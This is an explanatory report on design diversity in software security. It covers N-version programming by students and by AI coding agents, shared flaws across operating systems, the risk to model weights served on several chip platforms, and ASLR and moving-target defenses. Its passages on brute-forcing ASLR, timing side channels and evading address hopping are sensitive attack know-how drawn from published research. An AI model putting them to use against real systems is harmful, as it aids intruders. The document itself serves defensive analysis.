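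Every common fault that the preliminary analysis found involved programs from both universities, so the students' shared surroundings do not explain these faults. For example, one Virginia program failed 2,297 tests and one California program failed 936. They failed together on 325 tests, but would have done so on only about two if their failures had been independent.

About half of the 45 faults affected more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. Knight and Leveson did not think that unclear wording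 in the specification had caused any of the shared faults.

### The dispute over the result

Avizienis and three of his former students criticized the experiment in several papers and talks. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

One criticism of Knight and Leveson's experiment was that a later project at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had different results. Its participants wrote six programs in six languages, and only one pair of the 82 faults they removed before the acceptance tests was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults does not measure how often programs fail together. Some of the coincident failures in their own experiment came from faults in apparently unrelated parts of the code. The UCLA researchers had not tested their programs' failures for independence.

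The critics also called the 1986 work a classroom exercise, with a casual programming process, too little testing and a problem too small to allow much diversity. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA studies that had published failure rates. UCLA's 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, so its programmers had fewer ways to differ, which is a fair answer to the complaint about diversity. The complaint about using students is harder to dismiss, but it applies to the UCLA work too, and neither side had evidence about professional programmers.

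The best support for the 1986 result came from a NASA project in which teams at four universities wrote 20 programs. The project used a method close to UCLA's, and its researchers included one of the critics. After 921,000 tests, the researchers also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

Taking a majority vote among three of Knight and Leveson's programs cut the average from about 700 failures per million tests to about 40, and they did not conclude that the method was useless. But if the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the average would have been about 1, more than 30 times lower. Their main concern was software for airliners, where regulators in practice allow a critical system no more than one failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*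 that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates.

### Why hard inputs make failures coincide

Programs can fail on the same inputs even when their writers never communicate, because some inputs are harder to handle than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) expressed this observation as a formula in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*.

They imagined a large population of programmers who could all write software to the same specification. For each possible input x, θ(x) is the proportion of their programs that would fail on it. An easy input might have a θ of zero and a hard one a θ of 0.1. The chance p that a randomly chosen program fails on a randomly chosen input is the average of θ over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs:

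p = E[θ]

Now choose two programs independently and give both the same input. For that input, the chance that both fail is θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging over all inputs gives E[θ²]. The variance of a quantity, which measures how widely it is spread, is the average of its square minus the square of its average. For θ, that means Var(θ) = E[θ²] − p², and therefore:

chance that both fail = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

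If the failures were independent, the probability that both programs fail would be p², with no variance term. Because a variance cannot be negative, two programs chosen this way fail together, on average, at least as often as independence predicts. The two probabilities are equal only if every input that occurs is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee considered unlikely in most applications.

Suppose θ, the chance that a program fails on a given input, is 0.1 for 1 percent of inputs and zero for the rest. A single program then fails on 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000 inputs. Two programs fail together on 0.01 × 0.1², or 1 in 10,000, but if their failures were independent, the rate would be 1 in a million. The rate is higher because the first program fails only on hard inputs, so once it has failed, the second program's chance of failing on the same input rises from 0.1 percent to 10 percent.

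On a hard input, the chance that at least two of three programs fail is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. Since 1 percent of inputs are hard, the majority is wrong on 2.8 of every 10,000 inputs. Voting therefore makes the system between three and four times as reliable as a single program, but it would be more than 300 times as reliable if the programs failed independently across all inputs.

Adding more programs can compensate for shared failures, but it is expensive. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000 and the goal is fewer than one failure in a billion. If the programs failed independently, 5 would be enough, but the system would need 17. On some inputs, adding programs makes a wrong result more likely. If 60 percent of programmers would get an input wrong, a majority vote among many programs is almost certain to be wrong too.

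The formula gives averages over many possible pairs of programs. A particular pair may by chance never fail on the same input, but a buyer cannot assume this just because different people wrote its two programs.

### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's programs all come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different languages or ways of designing a program. Inputs that are hard with method A may be easy with method B, so each method has its own θ:

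chance that both fail = E[θA × θB] = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Two programs, one from each method, can then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In the earlier example, suppose that each method fails 10 percent of the time on its own hard 1 percent of inputs. If the two sets of hard inputs do not overlap, the programs never fail together. If half of the hard inputs are the same, they fail together on 1 input in 20,000, which is only half as often as if both programs used the same method. To fail together less often than independent programs would, the two methods would have to share fewer than 1 in 100 of their hard inputs. This is difficult to achieve because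 part of the difficulty usually lies in the problem itself.

In *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), Littlewood, Popov and Strigini reported clear evidence that diversity makes software somewhat more reliable than a single version, but no agreement on how much. They added that the reliability of any particular diverse system was still hard to evaluate.

### Programs written by language models

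N-version programming was mostly limited to safety-critical systems because writing the same software several times was expensive. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with producing many versions from one specification. Researchers can also use this approach to test Littlewood and Miller's idea by varying the model, the programming language and the instructions one at a time.

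In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They used the original missile specification, 23 models running in five agent products, and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 initial tests. The table compares the two experiments, each of which used one million tests.

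| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Tests on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected with independent failures | About 126 | About 115 |
| Average failures, one program | About 700 | 387 |
| Average failures, majority of three | About 40 | 131 |

Voting removed only about two-thirds of the failures in the agents' programs, compared with about 95 percent in the students'. This is a better measure of the practical effect than the number of tests on which programs failed together, which was 3.7 times the number expected if programs failed independently for the agents and 10 times for the students. Those ratios misleadingly make the agents' programs seem closer to independence, because a test on which two programs fail counts the same as one on which a dozen do.

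Some of the agents' improvement also came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. The other 47 averaged only about 173 failures, not far above the 131 for a majority of three. The students also had one very bad program, but their other 26 averaged about 360 failures, so voting helped the students' programs much more. Ron and colleagues call their result the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with agents is useful. It supports using voting to protect against accidentally choosing a bad program, but gives less reason to expect that voting among good programs will remove their remaining faults.

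Many of those faults came from one geometric mistake. Two of the 15 launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a wide, flat triangle, a smaller circle can contain them. The mistake appeared in all three languages. Both programs failed at least once in 146 pairs written in different languages, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

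One specification is a narrow basis for conclusions about software in general. Knight and Leveson also published that specification decades ago, so the models may have learned from the same discussions of it or even the same solutions. A larger study reduces both concerns. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) gave 224 programming-contest problems to twelve models, in five languages and with three styles of instruction, and kept the programs that passed three basic tests.

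On average, 88 percent of these programs were entirely correct. A majority vote raised that to 90 percent with three programs and 91 percent with five. This gain was only 43 or 44 percent of what it would have been if the programs had failed independently, and only about a quarter when all the programs came from the same model. Mixing languages helped a little. Changing the instructions had almost no effect, even though one version told the models to be unconventional. An organization that wants diverse code should therefore try different models before different prompts.

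Choosing one good model might work better than combining several. GPT-OSS, the strongest model in the study, was right 98 percent of the time on its own, and no combination beat it. Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models available. The failures of the stronger models they tested overlapped less with those of other models, so combinations of newer models may be more useful.

Their calculation of independence assumes that every test is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee's model suggests is unrealistic. Some of the shared failures may therefore come from difficult tests rather than similar tendencies in the models, though the programs fail together in either case.

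Programs that fail in different ways can also share a mistake. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns. Nogueira and colleagues read the code and found that most of the programs had the same underlying flaw. These programs relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the grid's contents were arranged.

### From accidents to attackers

All of these calculations assume that inputs arrive in the course of normal use, but an attacker chooses them. In the 1986 experiment, two inputs in a million made eight of the 27 programs fail. Most users would never encounter such an input, but an attacker who finds one can send it whenever it is useful.

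The earlier example, in which 1 percent of inputs are hard and each program fails on a tenth of them, shows the size of the difference:

| | Independent failures | Ordinary inputs | Attacker who picks a hard input |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program fails | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Two programs both fail | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Majority of three fails | About 3 in a million | 2.8 in 10,000 | 2.8 in 100 |

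The last column still covers only one attempt by the attacker. An attacker with copies of both programs can test them privately before attacking the victim. If 1 percent of the hard inputs make both programs fail, trying 100 of them at random gives about a 63 percent chance of finding one that does (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Most of the reliability in the middle column comes from hard inputs being rare in normal use, which offers little protection against such an attacker.

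Hard inputs are also fairly easy to guess. Nogueira and colleagues ran separate tests with edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, which people looking for security flaws usually try early. On ordinary inputs, 66 percent of program pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict, and on edge cases 72 percent did. On one problem, many of the programs used a needlessly slow method and ran out of time on the same large inputs. An attacker could use an input like that to stall several supposedly diverse services at once, although contest programs are only a rough guide to the software organizations run.

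The formula can also describe differences between attackers. In the VPN example, the attacker had a 10 percent chance of breaking each product. Suppose this is an average across two equal groups of attackers, a capable group with a 20 percent chance against each product and a group with no chance against either. The average chance of breaking both products is then 2 percent (0.5 × 0.2²), twice the earlier estimate. For the capable group, it is 4 percent. An organization worried about APTs should use the 4 percent figure, even if the flaws in the two products are unrelated.

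The step from accidents to attacks may weaken diversity as a defense less than this suggests, because these experiments count any wrong result as a failure, while an intruder usually needs a particular one, such as control of the machine. An input that gives control of one program may only crash another.

This gives new weight to an argument by Joseph, a critic of Knight and Leveson, that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if the programs make similar errors at the same time. Knight and Leveson rejected the argument, replying that a system which gives no answer has failed too. That is true of an aircraft in flight, but a system that approves software updates can usually tolerate stopping when its programs disagree, as the Swedish signals did. An attacker would then have to make the programs agree on a wrong answer. The attacker could still cause a shutdown, but that may be acceptable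 if it blocks a malicious update.

Voting does much less to protect secrets. If each program can read the same confidential data, an intruder who takes control of any one of them can send the data out without waiting for the vote.

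## Mixing operating systems, products and suppliers

Few organizations can pay several teams to write the same program, but most can buy similar products from different companies. A company might run its servers on Linux and its office computers on Windows, put one maker's firewall behind another's, or divide its computing between two cloud suppliers. How well this protects a secret depends partly on how many flaws the products share, but even more on whether an intruder has to break every product or only one.

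### The monoculture argument

In 2003, Geer, Bace and five other security specialists published *Cyber Insecurity: The Cost of Monopoly*. They warned about software monocultures, in which so many computers run the same product that one flaw exposes them all, and recommended diversity as a remedy. Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013) recall in *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* that the report caused controversy in the security industry.

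The WannaCry ransomware of May 2017 is a good example of what Geer and his coauthors feared. It infected more than 300,000 computers in 150 countries by exploiting Windows file sharing, and many British hospitals and surgeries had to turn patients away, according to *From Analysing Operating System Vulnerabilities to Designing Multiversion Intrusion-Tolerant Architectures* (Gorbenko, Romanovsky and colleagues, 2019).

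The argument for diversity is strongest for society as a whole. If half the world's companies ran one system and half ran another, a self-spreading program with a single exploit could infect only half of them. But a state group that wants one company's secrets only needs an exploit for what that company runs, so variety among other companies does not protect it. Variety inside the company might help, but it also gives the staff more products to secure.

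A monoculture can do damage even without an attacker. In July 2024, CrowdStrike, which sells EDR software, sent out a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers around the world. An organization that had divided its machines between two security products would have kept some of them running. Releasing the update to a few customers first would also have limited the damage, without anyone paying for a second product.

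This is evidence about availability, meaning whether systems keep working. Nobody stole anything, and a second security product would not necessarily have made theft harder. A thief who wanted a document stored on both groups of machines could have attacked whichever group had the weaker product.

### Flaws that operating systems share

The best data on shared flaws come from NIST's National Vulnerability Database, which lists the products that each reported flaw affects. Garcia, Bessani and colleagues used it in *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (2011) to compare 11 server operating systems, examining 1,887 flaws reported between 1994 and September 2010. Their 2013 study extended the data to 2011 and covered 2,270 flaws.

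The table gives some of the 55 pairs from the later study. The last column counts only flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network on a server without extra applications.

| Pair | Flaws in the first | Flaws in the second | Shared, all software | Shared, bare server attacked remotely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows Server 2003 and 2008 | 560 | 334 | 282 | 40 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 153 | 279 | 57 | 33 |
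| Debian and Red Hat | 213 | 444 | 66 | 13 |
| Red Hat and Windows Server 2003 | 444 | 560 | 2 | 1 |
| NetBSD and Ubuntu | 143 | 90 | 0 | 0 |

Systems from the same family, such as two versions of Windows, share many flaws because they share code, while systems from different families share very few. Across all 11 systems, 180 flaws of the kind in the last column affected more than one system. Of these, 130 affected two, 43 affected three, and only 7 affected four or more. Three of those seven let a remote attacker run commands with high privileges. Another three were in how systems handle TCP, a basic internet protocol, and could only disrupt service.

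Garcia and colleagues also tested whether past data could help an organization choose operating systems that would continue to share few flaws. They considered an intrusion-tolerant service, in which several servers do the same work and agree on each answer. A typical design needs four servers to tolerate one that an intruder controls. Using flaws from 1994 to 2005, they chose Windows Server 2003, Solaris, Debian and OpenBSD as the most diverse set. Between 2006 and 2010, only one flaw affected more than one of these systems. If all four servers had run Debian, which had the fewest earlier flaws of any single system, they would have shared nine flaws.

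The one shared flaw still matters because it affected two of the four servers, and the design tolerates the loss of only one. The count also leaves out flaws in the application the servers run. If all four run the same application, a flaw in it affects all of them, whatever their operating systems. Garcia and colleagues summarize a similar study of four database products, which found few bugs that affected more than one product and none that made more than two fail. That study covered bugs in general, so it is only indirect evidence about security.

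### How far to trust the counts

A count of reported flaws is only a rough substitute for a count of possible attacks. Garcia and colleagues point out that the database does not show whether anyone can exploit a flaw, or whether the person who reported it checked every system listed. A shared flaw may also need a separate exploit for each system, in which case the counts understate the benefit of diversity. They may also overstate it, because researchers examine popular products more closely and shared flaws in a little-used system may go unreported. The published counts also differ between studies, with one TCP flaw listed in nine of the operating systems in the 2011 study and in six in the 2013 study.

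The largest known gap concerns Linux. The database often lists a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the system, under the kernel's name and not under Ubuntu or Red Hat. Garcia and colleagues acknowledge missing these entries. Gorbenko and colleagues included them in a study of six systems from 2012 to 2017 and found much more overlap. Ubuntu and Red Hat shared 155 flaws, compared with 28 in the whole 2013 study, and 96 of the 155 were in the kernel. Of the 416 flaws in Novell's SUSE Linux, 330 also affected Ubuntu. The studies cover different periods and versions, so the missing kernel entries explain only part of the increase, but two brands of Linux still provide little diversity. Windows shared no flaws with the other five systems, which supports the earlier finding about different families.

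The two groups also disagree about whether different releases of the same system are diverse. The answer matters because staff who know one release can usually run another. Garcia and colleagues compared 17 releases of Debian and Red Hat and found no shared flaws in 85 percent of the pairs. But Gorbenko and colleagues report that 62 of the 63 flaws in one version of Apple's macOS also affected a version five releases older, and that Windows Server 2016 shared 123 of its 165 flaws with the 2012 edition.

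This may be partly because the database sometimes omits obsolete releases that are vulnerable, as Garcia and colleagues note. Some of their apparently unrelated pairs may therefore never have been checked. Older releases may also no longer receive patches, so organizations should be cautious about using them for diversity.

### Layers and copies

As with the two VPN products, the effect of diversity on theft depends on whether an attacker must break every product or only one. Suppose a state group has a 5 percent chance of breaking any one product, independent of the others. If it must break three layers, each a different product, to reach a secret, its chance is 0.05³, or 0.0125 percent. If three different servers each hold a readable copy of the secret, it only has to break one, and its chance is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3 percent.

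An organization can also split a secret cryptographically so that a thief needs any two of three parts to recover it. If the thief has a 5 percent chance of stealing each part, independent of the others, the chance of recovering the secret is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7 percent.

These figures again assume independence, but one stolen administrator password or one flaw in shared code might let an attacker into all three. The middle column below assumes a 1 percent chance that the attacker has a password or flaw like this, while keeping the total chance of a break-in at 5 percent for each product.

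| What the thief must break | Products fail only together | 1% chance of a shared weakness | Products fail independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three layers | 5% | 1.0% | 0.0125% |
| Any two of three parts | 5% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| Any one of three copies | 5% | 12.5% | 14.3% |

A small shared weakness removes most of the benefit of the layers, raising the chance of breaking all three from 0.0125 percent to about 1 percent, or 80 times as much. Because most of this higher risk comes from the shared weakness, making the three products even more different would achieve little, while separating their administrators and passwords might achieve much more.

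Diversity makes theft easier when each server holds a complete, readable copy of a secret. If three such servers have identical flaws, an attacker who cannot break into the first cannot break into the others. If their flaws differ, the attacker has two more chances. Diversity helps protect a secret when an intruder must get past every product, or when no single product holds enough of the secret to be useful.

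Firewalls show how hard it is to build independent layers. Two firewalls of different makes, placed in series, protect against a flaw in either one, because an attacker who takes over the outer firewall still has to get through the inner one. But both have to let the organization's own traffic through, so an intruder with a valid login can pass both on the same permitted connection without exploiting a flaw in either. Staff may also copy a mistaken rule from one to the other.

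### What three Linux systems did for secrecy

Gorbenko and colleagues found the same reversal in real vulnerability data. They considered a service in which a proxy server sits between users and several Linux servers, sends every request to all of them and compares their answers. Each Linux server holds all the data. With three of them, the service stays available if one still answers, and its answers stay correct if two agree. It stays confidential only if none of the three leaks data.

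The researchers counted the remotely exploitable flaws from 2012 to 2017 that would be enough on their own to defeat each kind of protection:

| Servers | Availability | Integrity (correct answers) | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUSE | 145 | 91 | 99 |
| Red Hat | 354 | 267 | 275 |
| Ubuntu | 496 | 335 | 336 |
| SUSE and Red Hat | 46 | 91 | 329 |
| All three | 24 | 99 | 577 |

Using all three operating systems together cut the number of flaws that could stop the service to a sixth of the number for SUSE alone, but raised the number that could leak data almost sixfold. Integrity was no better than with SUSE alone, though much better than with either of the other two alone. Gorbenko and colleagues advise against combining all three where confidentiality is critical.

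They also assume that an intruder gets only one attempt, because the proxy identifies a compromised server and staff clean it before a second attack. This favors the defender, since an APT with a separate exploit for each server might use them all at once, and could then stop the service or falsify its answers even if the servers share no flaw. The confidentiality result does not depend on this assumption, because one exploit is enough to breach confidentiality.

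The proxy might prevent some of those leaks, however. If a compromised server puts stolen data in its answer, the answer will differ from the others and the proxy can block it. This works only if the servers have no other connection to the outside, and even then an intruder could try to hide a little data in answers that look normal.

### Model weights on several kinds of chip

An AI laboratory might serve the same model on NVIDIA's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium to get enough computing power, or to keep the model available when one supplier has an outage. Each platform has its own drivers and supporting software, and probably some of its own administrators. Each also needs a complete copy of the weights in a format it can use.

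This arrangement is the least favorable for protecting the weights, because a thief who breaches any one platform can steal them. It may still help the laboratory keep serving the model during an attack, since an exploit for NVIDIA's driver probably will not work on a TPU. If each platform has an independent 5 percent chance of being breached, moving from one platform to three raises the chance of theft from 5 to 14.3 percent. To keep the total at 5 percent, the laboratory would have to reduce the chance for each platform to about 1.7 percent while dividing its security staff among three kinds of system.

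The increase is smaller if most of the risk comes from systems that the platforms share. For example, all three platforms may receive the weights from the same storage system, and a thief who controls that system does not need to attack any of the chips. If shared systems account for 4 of the 5 percentage points, adding two platforms raises the total only to about 7 percent. A laboratory needs to know where its existing risk lies before it can estimate how much a new type of chip adds.

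A second layer of defense can reduce the risk by more than the extra copies add. The laboratory could send all outgoing traffic through one gateway that limits how much data may leave. If a thief has a 14.3 percent chance of breaking at least one platform and a separate 5 percent chance of breaking the gateway, the chance of breaking both is about 0.7 percent. The gateway is a good place to use a different supplier, because a flaw that opens a platform should not also open the gateway. It also needs different administrators, or one stolen account could defeat both layers.

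### Patching, expertise and mistakes

Every additional product needs patches. In the data from Gorbenko and colleagues, an organization running only SUSE had to fix 416 flaws in six years. One running SUSE, Red Hat and Ubuntu had to fix 1,967, counting a flaw once for each system that needs a fix. Suppliers combine many fixes in one update, so the work does not grow in proportion, but the organization still has to follow three sets of announcements and test three sets of updates.

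Suppliers also differ in how quickly they fix flaws. The average time from a flaw's first appearance in the public catalog to a fix ranged from 89 days for Ubuntu to 130 for Red Hat. These averages probably overstate the danger, because companies often reserve a catalog number before they announce a flaw. The difference still matters when suppliers share a flaw, because once the faster supplier publishes its fix, attackers can study the change and use what they learn against the slower supplier's customers.

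NIST's general catalog of controls, reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-29*, also warns that diversity adds complexity, which may lead to mistakes and unauthorized configurations. For example, a team that knows Linux well may misconfigure its first Windows servers, and an intruder can exploit those mistakes even if the software itself has no flaws.

Garcia and colleagues think an organization can estimate most of these costs fairly easily. The costs include extra products and hardware, more complicated management, and recovery that may be harder after some failures. They consider the security benefit much harder to predict, partly because many organizations do not know how secure they were to begin with. They still consider diversity a reasonable and fairly cheap precaution for organizations with serious security concerns and software that already runs on several systems.

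Automation may reduce the work. *Lazarus* (Garcia, Bessani and Neves, 2019) automatically manages diversity in intrusion-tolerant services, and *PatchyBFT* (2026) uses language models to diversify such services automatically. But software that can change every server is a shared weakness, because an intruder who takes control of it could alter all the servers at once, however different their operating systems are.

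## Randomizing and moving systems

Buying different products gives an organization a handful of variants at most. Software can create thousands automatically by rearranging each copy of a program in memory or changing machines' network addresses. The organization still runs one product, so its staff have only one to learn and patch.

| Method | What the attacker must guess or find | Main cost to the defender |
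|---|---|---|
| Address space layout randomization (ASLR) | How far each large block of memory has shifted | Small, but programs must be built to run at any address |
| Compiler randomization | The order and spacing of items within a program | Deeper analysis of each program |
| Instruction-set randomization | The key that scrambles a program's instructions | Unscrambling every instruction as it runs |
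| Changing network addresses | The target's current address | Equipment that translates addresses |
| Relocating workloads | The machine that now runs the service | Spare machines and repeated copying |
| Splitting data | The location of every piece | Reassembling the data for each use |

The first three methods defend against exploits of memory flaws. In a typical exploit, the attacker sends a program more data than it has set aside room for. The excess overwrites neighboring memory, including the address of the instruction that the program will run next. The attacker replaces this address with that of a more useful instruction, and so has to know where that instruction is in memory. Without ASLR, it may be in the same place on every machine that runs the same version of the program.

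Instruction-set randomization scrambles a program's instructions with a random key and unscrambles them just before they run. Any code an attacker inserts also goes through the unscrambling, which turns it into nonsense.

### What constant change adds

Suppose a program has N equally likely layouts and the attacker can tell whether a guess was right. If the layout stays fixed, the attacker never has to repeat a wrong guess. The right one is equally likely to come first, second or last, so the average number of tries is:

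(1 + 2 + … + N) ÷ N = (N + 1) ÷ 2

If the defender picks a new layout after every try, the attacker learns nothing from earlier failures. Each guess has a 1 in N chance of success, and the average number of guesses needed rises to N. Constant change therefore at most doubles the attacker's work. Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight (2011), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, point out that this is worth at most one extra bit of randomness. Going from 16 random bits to 17 has about the same effect, and the defender only has to do it once.

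Shacham and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, attacked the Apache web server on a 32-bit Linux system with ASLR. The system used only 16 bits to randomize the location of the shared library they needed, so there were 65,536 possible positions. They repeatedly guessed the address of a function that makes a program pause. A wrong guess usually crashed the process handling the connection, while a right one made the connection hang. From that address they could calculate the location of every other function in the library.

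The attack took 216 seconds on average, at about 150 guesses a second. Changing the layout after every guess would have raised the average to about seven minutes. Brad, a contributor to the Dailydave security mailing list, objected that the result depended on an Apache setting that allows 150 simultaneous connections, and that other server programs behave differently. His objection to the exact time is fair, but an attack at a tenth of the speed would still take only 36 minutes.

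Limiting the number of guesses would help much more. The attack needed more than 32,000 guesses on average, nearly all of which caused a crash. If the server had shut down after 100 crashes, the attacker's chance of success would have been about 0.15 percent (100 ÷ 65,536). But anyone able to cause 100 crashes could then take the service offline.

### Attacks outside the factor of two

The calculation assumes that a wrong guess reveals nothing except that it was wrong. In some attacks, the attacker can learn the secret piece by piece, and constant change is much more effective against these. Evans and colleagues give the example of a four-byte key that an attacker can work out one byte at a time. Each byte has 256 possible values, so the attacker needs at most 1,024 guesses, and about 514 on average, instead of billions.

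If the defender changes the key after every 100 guesses, the attacker has to find all four bytes within one set of 100. By Evans and colleagues' formula, the chance of success within 1,024 guesses falls from certainty to about 0.9 percent, and the average number of guesses needed rises to roughly 110,000. They still consider this ineffective, because an automated attacker can soon make that many guesses. Changing the key every 25 guesses raises the average to about 8.5 million. They report that software can replace instruction-set keys every 100 milliseconds while slowing a program by 14 percent on average. At 150 guesses a second, that would allow about 15 guesses per key.

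Other attacks do not depend on the secret, so changing it does not stop them. An attacker can avoid instruction-set randomization by using return-oriented programming, which strings together fragments of the program's own code. An attacker may also find memory that the system did not randomize, or trick the program into applying the secret transformation to the attacker's data. Randomizing a web server's memory does not stop SQL injection, in which a visitor enters database commands into a web form. It also does not stop somebody who logs in with a stolen password, as the BRICKSTORM operators often did.

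An N-variant system runs two or more copies of a program on the same input, with no memory addresses in common. An exploit that relies on a particular address can work in at most one copy, and the difference in behavior reveals the attack, so the defense does not depend on secrets. Unlike N-version programming, this approach needs only one program, and the copies are certain to differ in a way that matters for that kind of exploit. However, everything must run at least twice, and Evans and colleagues warn that harmless differences in timing can make the copies disagree, particularly when a program does several things at once.

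### From guessing to reading memory

64-bit processors have a far larger range of addresses than 32-bit ones, but operating systems use only part of it for randomization. *Cybersecurity through Entropy Injection* (2025), a preprint, gives the number of random bits used for the stack and heap, which hold a program's working data, and for libraries, which are shared code.

| System | Stack | Heap | Libraries |
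|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 10 | 19 | 24 | 19 |
| Linux, 64-bit | 22 | 13 | 28 |
| macOS | 16 | 14 | 16 |

At 150 guesses a second, finding a library's address would take about 10 days on average on Linux, 29 minutes on Windows and less than four minutes on macOS. These times vary with versions and settings, and they assume that the program restarts with the same layout after every crash, which many programs do not do. Even so, a 64-bit processor does not by itself make guessing impractical.

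Ordinary ASLR moves each large block of code as a unit, so everything inside it stays the same distance apart. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) explains that one leaked address can then be enough to calculate all the code addresses. An attacker who can do this doesn't have to guess, so using 28 random bits instead of 16 gives no extra protection. A small mistake can leak an address. For example, a program may copy a piece of text without its end marker, then keep printing into neighboring memory, which may contain an address.

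Compiler randomization also shuffles the contents of each block, so one leaked address reveals less about the others. But a flaw that lets an attacker read memory repeatedly may reveal the new arrangement.

Attackers can also infer the layout from how long the processor takes to respond. In *AVX Timing Side-Channel Attacks against Address Space Layout Randomization* (2023), a program already running on a Windows 10 machine found the region containing the kernel among 262,144 possible positions in 60 milliseconds on average. On Linux, the kernel's virtual address has at most nine random bits, or 512 positions, according to *Exploiting Interfaces of Secure Encrypted Virtual Machines* (2020). Kernel randomization is therefore a weak obstacle for an intruder who can already run programs on the machine and wants full control of it.

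ASLR was still one of the most widely used defenses of this kind in 2025, and it remains worthwhile because it adds so little overhead. An attacker exploiting a memory flaw often needs a second flaw that leaks an address, which makes a reliable exploit more expensive to develop. A state group can afford this, particularly if it can reuse the exploit against many organizations.

### Changing network addresses

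Moving target defense applies the same idea to a network. Jafarian's doctoral dissertation describes a system in which each machine keeps its real address but other machines reach it through a temporary one. When a user looks up the machine's name, the network returns the current temporary address, and a gateway near the destination translates it to the real one. Existing connections keep their old addresses, so they do not break. The system can change addresses every 10 seconds, compared with every 10 to 15 minutes for an earlier method that reconfigured the machines themselves.

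If a network's addresses stay fixed, an intruder who scans every possible address once will find every machine that answers. If addresses change at random as fast as the intruder scans, Jafarian calculates that one full scan will miss any particular machine 37 percent of the time. By the same calculation, two scans will miss it 14 percent of the time and five scans less than 1 percent. Changing addresses could therefore slow a fast-spreading worm, but it matters much less against an intruder who stays for a year and can keep scanning, unless the repeated scans reveal the intruder.

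In Jafarian's simulations of worms, every infected machine joined the scanning. Address changes protected about 40 percent of machines from infection when each infected machine made one probe a second and addresses changed every second. They protected only 12 percent when each infected machine made five probes a second and addresses changed every five seconds.

A patient intruder may not need to scan, because an intruder on an employee's computer can find machines by name, as legitimate users do. An intruder can also recognize a machine by its features, such as being the only one that runs a particular program. *On the Resilience of Network-based Moving Target Defense Techniques* describes Hostbuster, a tool that recognizes machines by their traffic after their addresses have changed. Its developers tested it on real traffic from the University of Oxford and found its profiles of machines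 robust.

Jafarian's more elaborate design overcomes some of these objections. It surrounds each machine with identical-looking decoys and gives every machine its own set of addresses for reaching the others, so a list compiled on one machine doesn't work on another. It also treats a connection without a recent name lookup as a scan and redirects it to a decoy, though an intruder who looks up the name first would avoid that trap. A network of 1,000 machines would need almost a million addresses to give each machine a unique address for every other.

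He calculates that separate address lists alone can make an APT's attack take 10 times as long as on a fixed network with the same number of decoys. However, he assumes that the intruder must break into a chain of machines equal in number to the square root of the network's size, or about 32 on a network of 1,000. In CISA's BRICKSTORM case, the intruders reached vCenter after controlling only a few machines. The delay in his formula is proportional to the length of the chain, so if a chain of 32 made an attack take 10 times as long, a chain of four would make it take only about 1.3 times as long.

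The translation equipment also needs rules for which machines may communicate. In *Empirical Assessment of Network-based Moving Target Defense Approaches*, Van Leeuwen, Stout and Urias found that covering every pair on a network of n machines would take 2n² rules, or two million for 1,000 machines. They reduced the number on their emulated company network by letting workstations connect to servers but not to one another. This restriction is ordinary segmentation, which would hinder lateral movement even if addresses never changed.

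### Trials with attackers

Experiments on moving networks go back at least to a program run by DARPA, the US military research agency. In *Dynamic approaches to thwart adversary intelligence gathering*, Kewley, Fink and colleagues (2001) tested changing addresses and port numbers on an experimental network. They reported that this disrupted an adversary eavesdropping on traffic and helped detection tools find one.

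Later work was less favorable to address changes alone. Jafarian, Niakanlahiji and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-dimensional Host Identity Anonymization for Defeating Skilled Attackers*, concluded that changing addresses slows naive attackers but is ineffective against skilled people. They combined address changes with four other measures, including disguising each machine's identifying features and adding realistic honeypots with believable content. In their tests with a group of white-hat hackers (people who break into systems with permission), the combination made the network significantly harder to map. This result, from researchers testing their own design, supports the combination but is little evidence of how much the address changes contributed.

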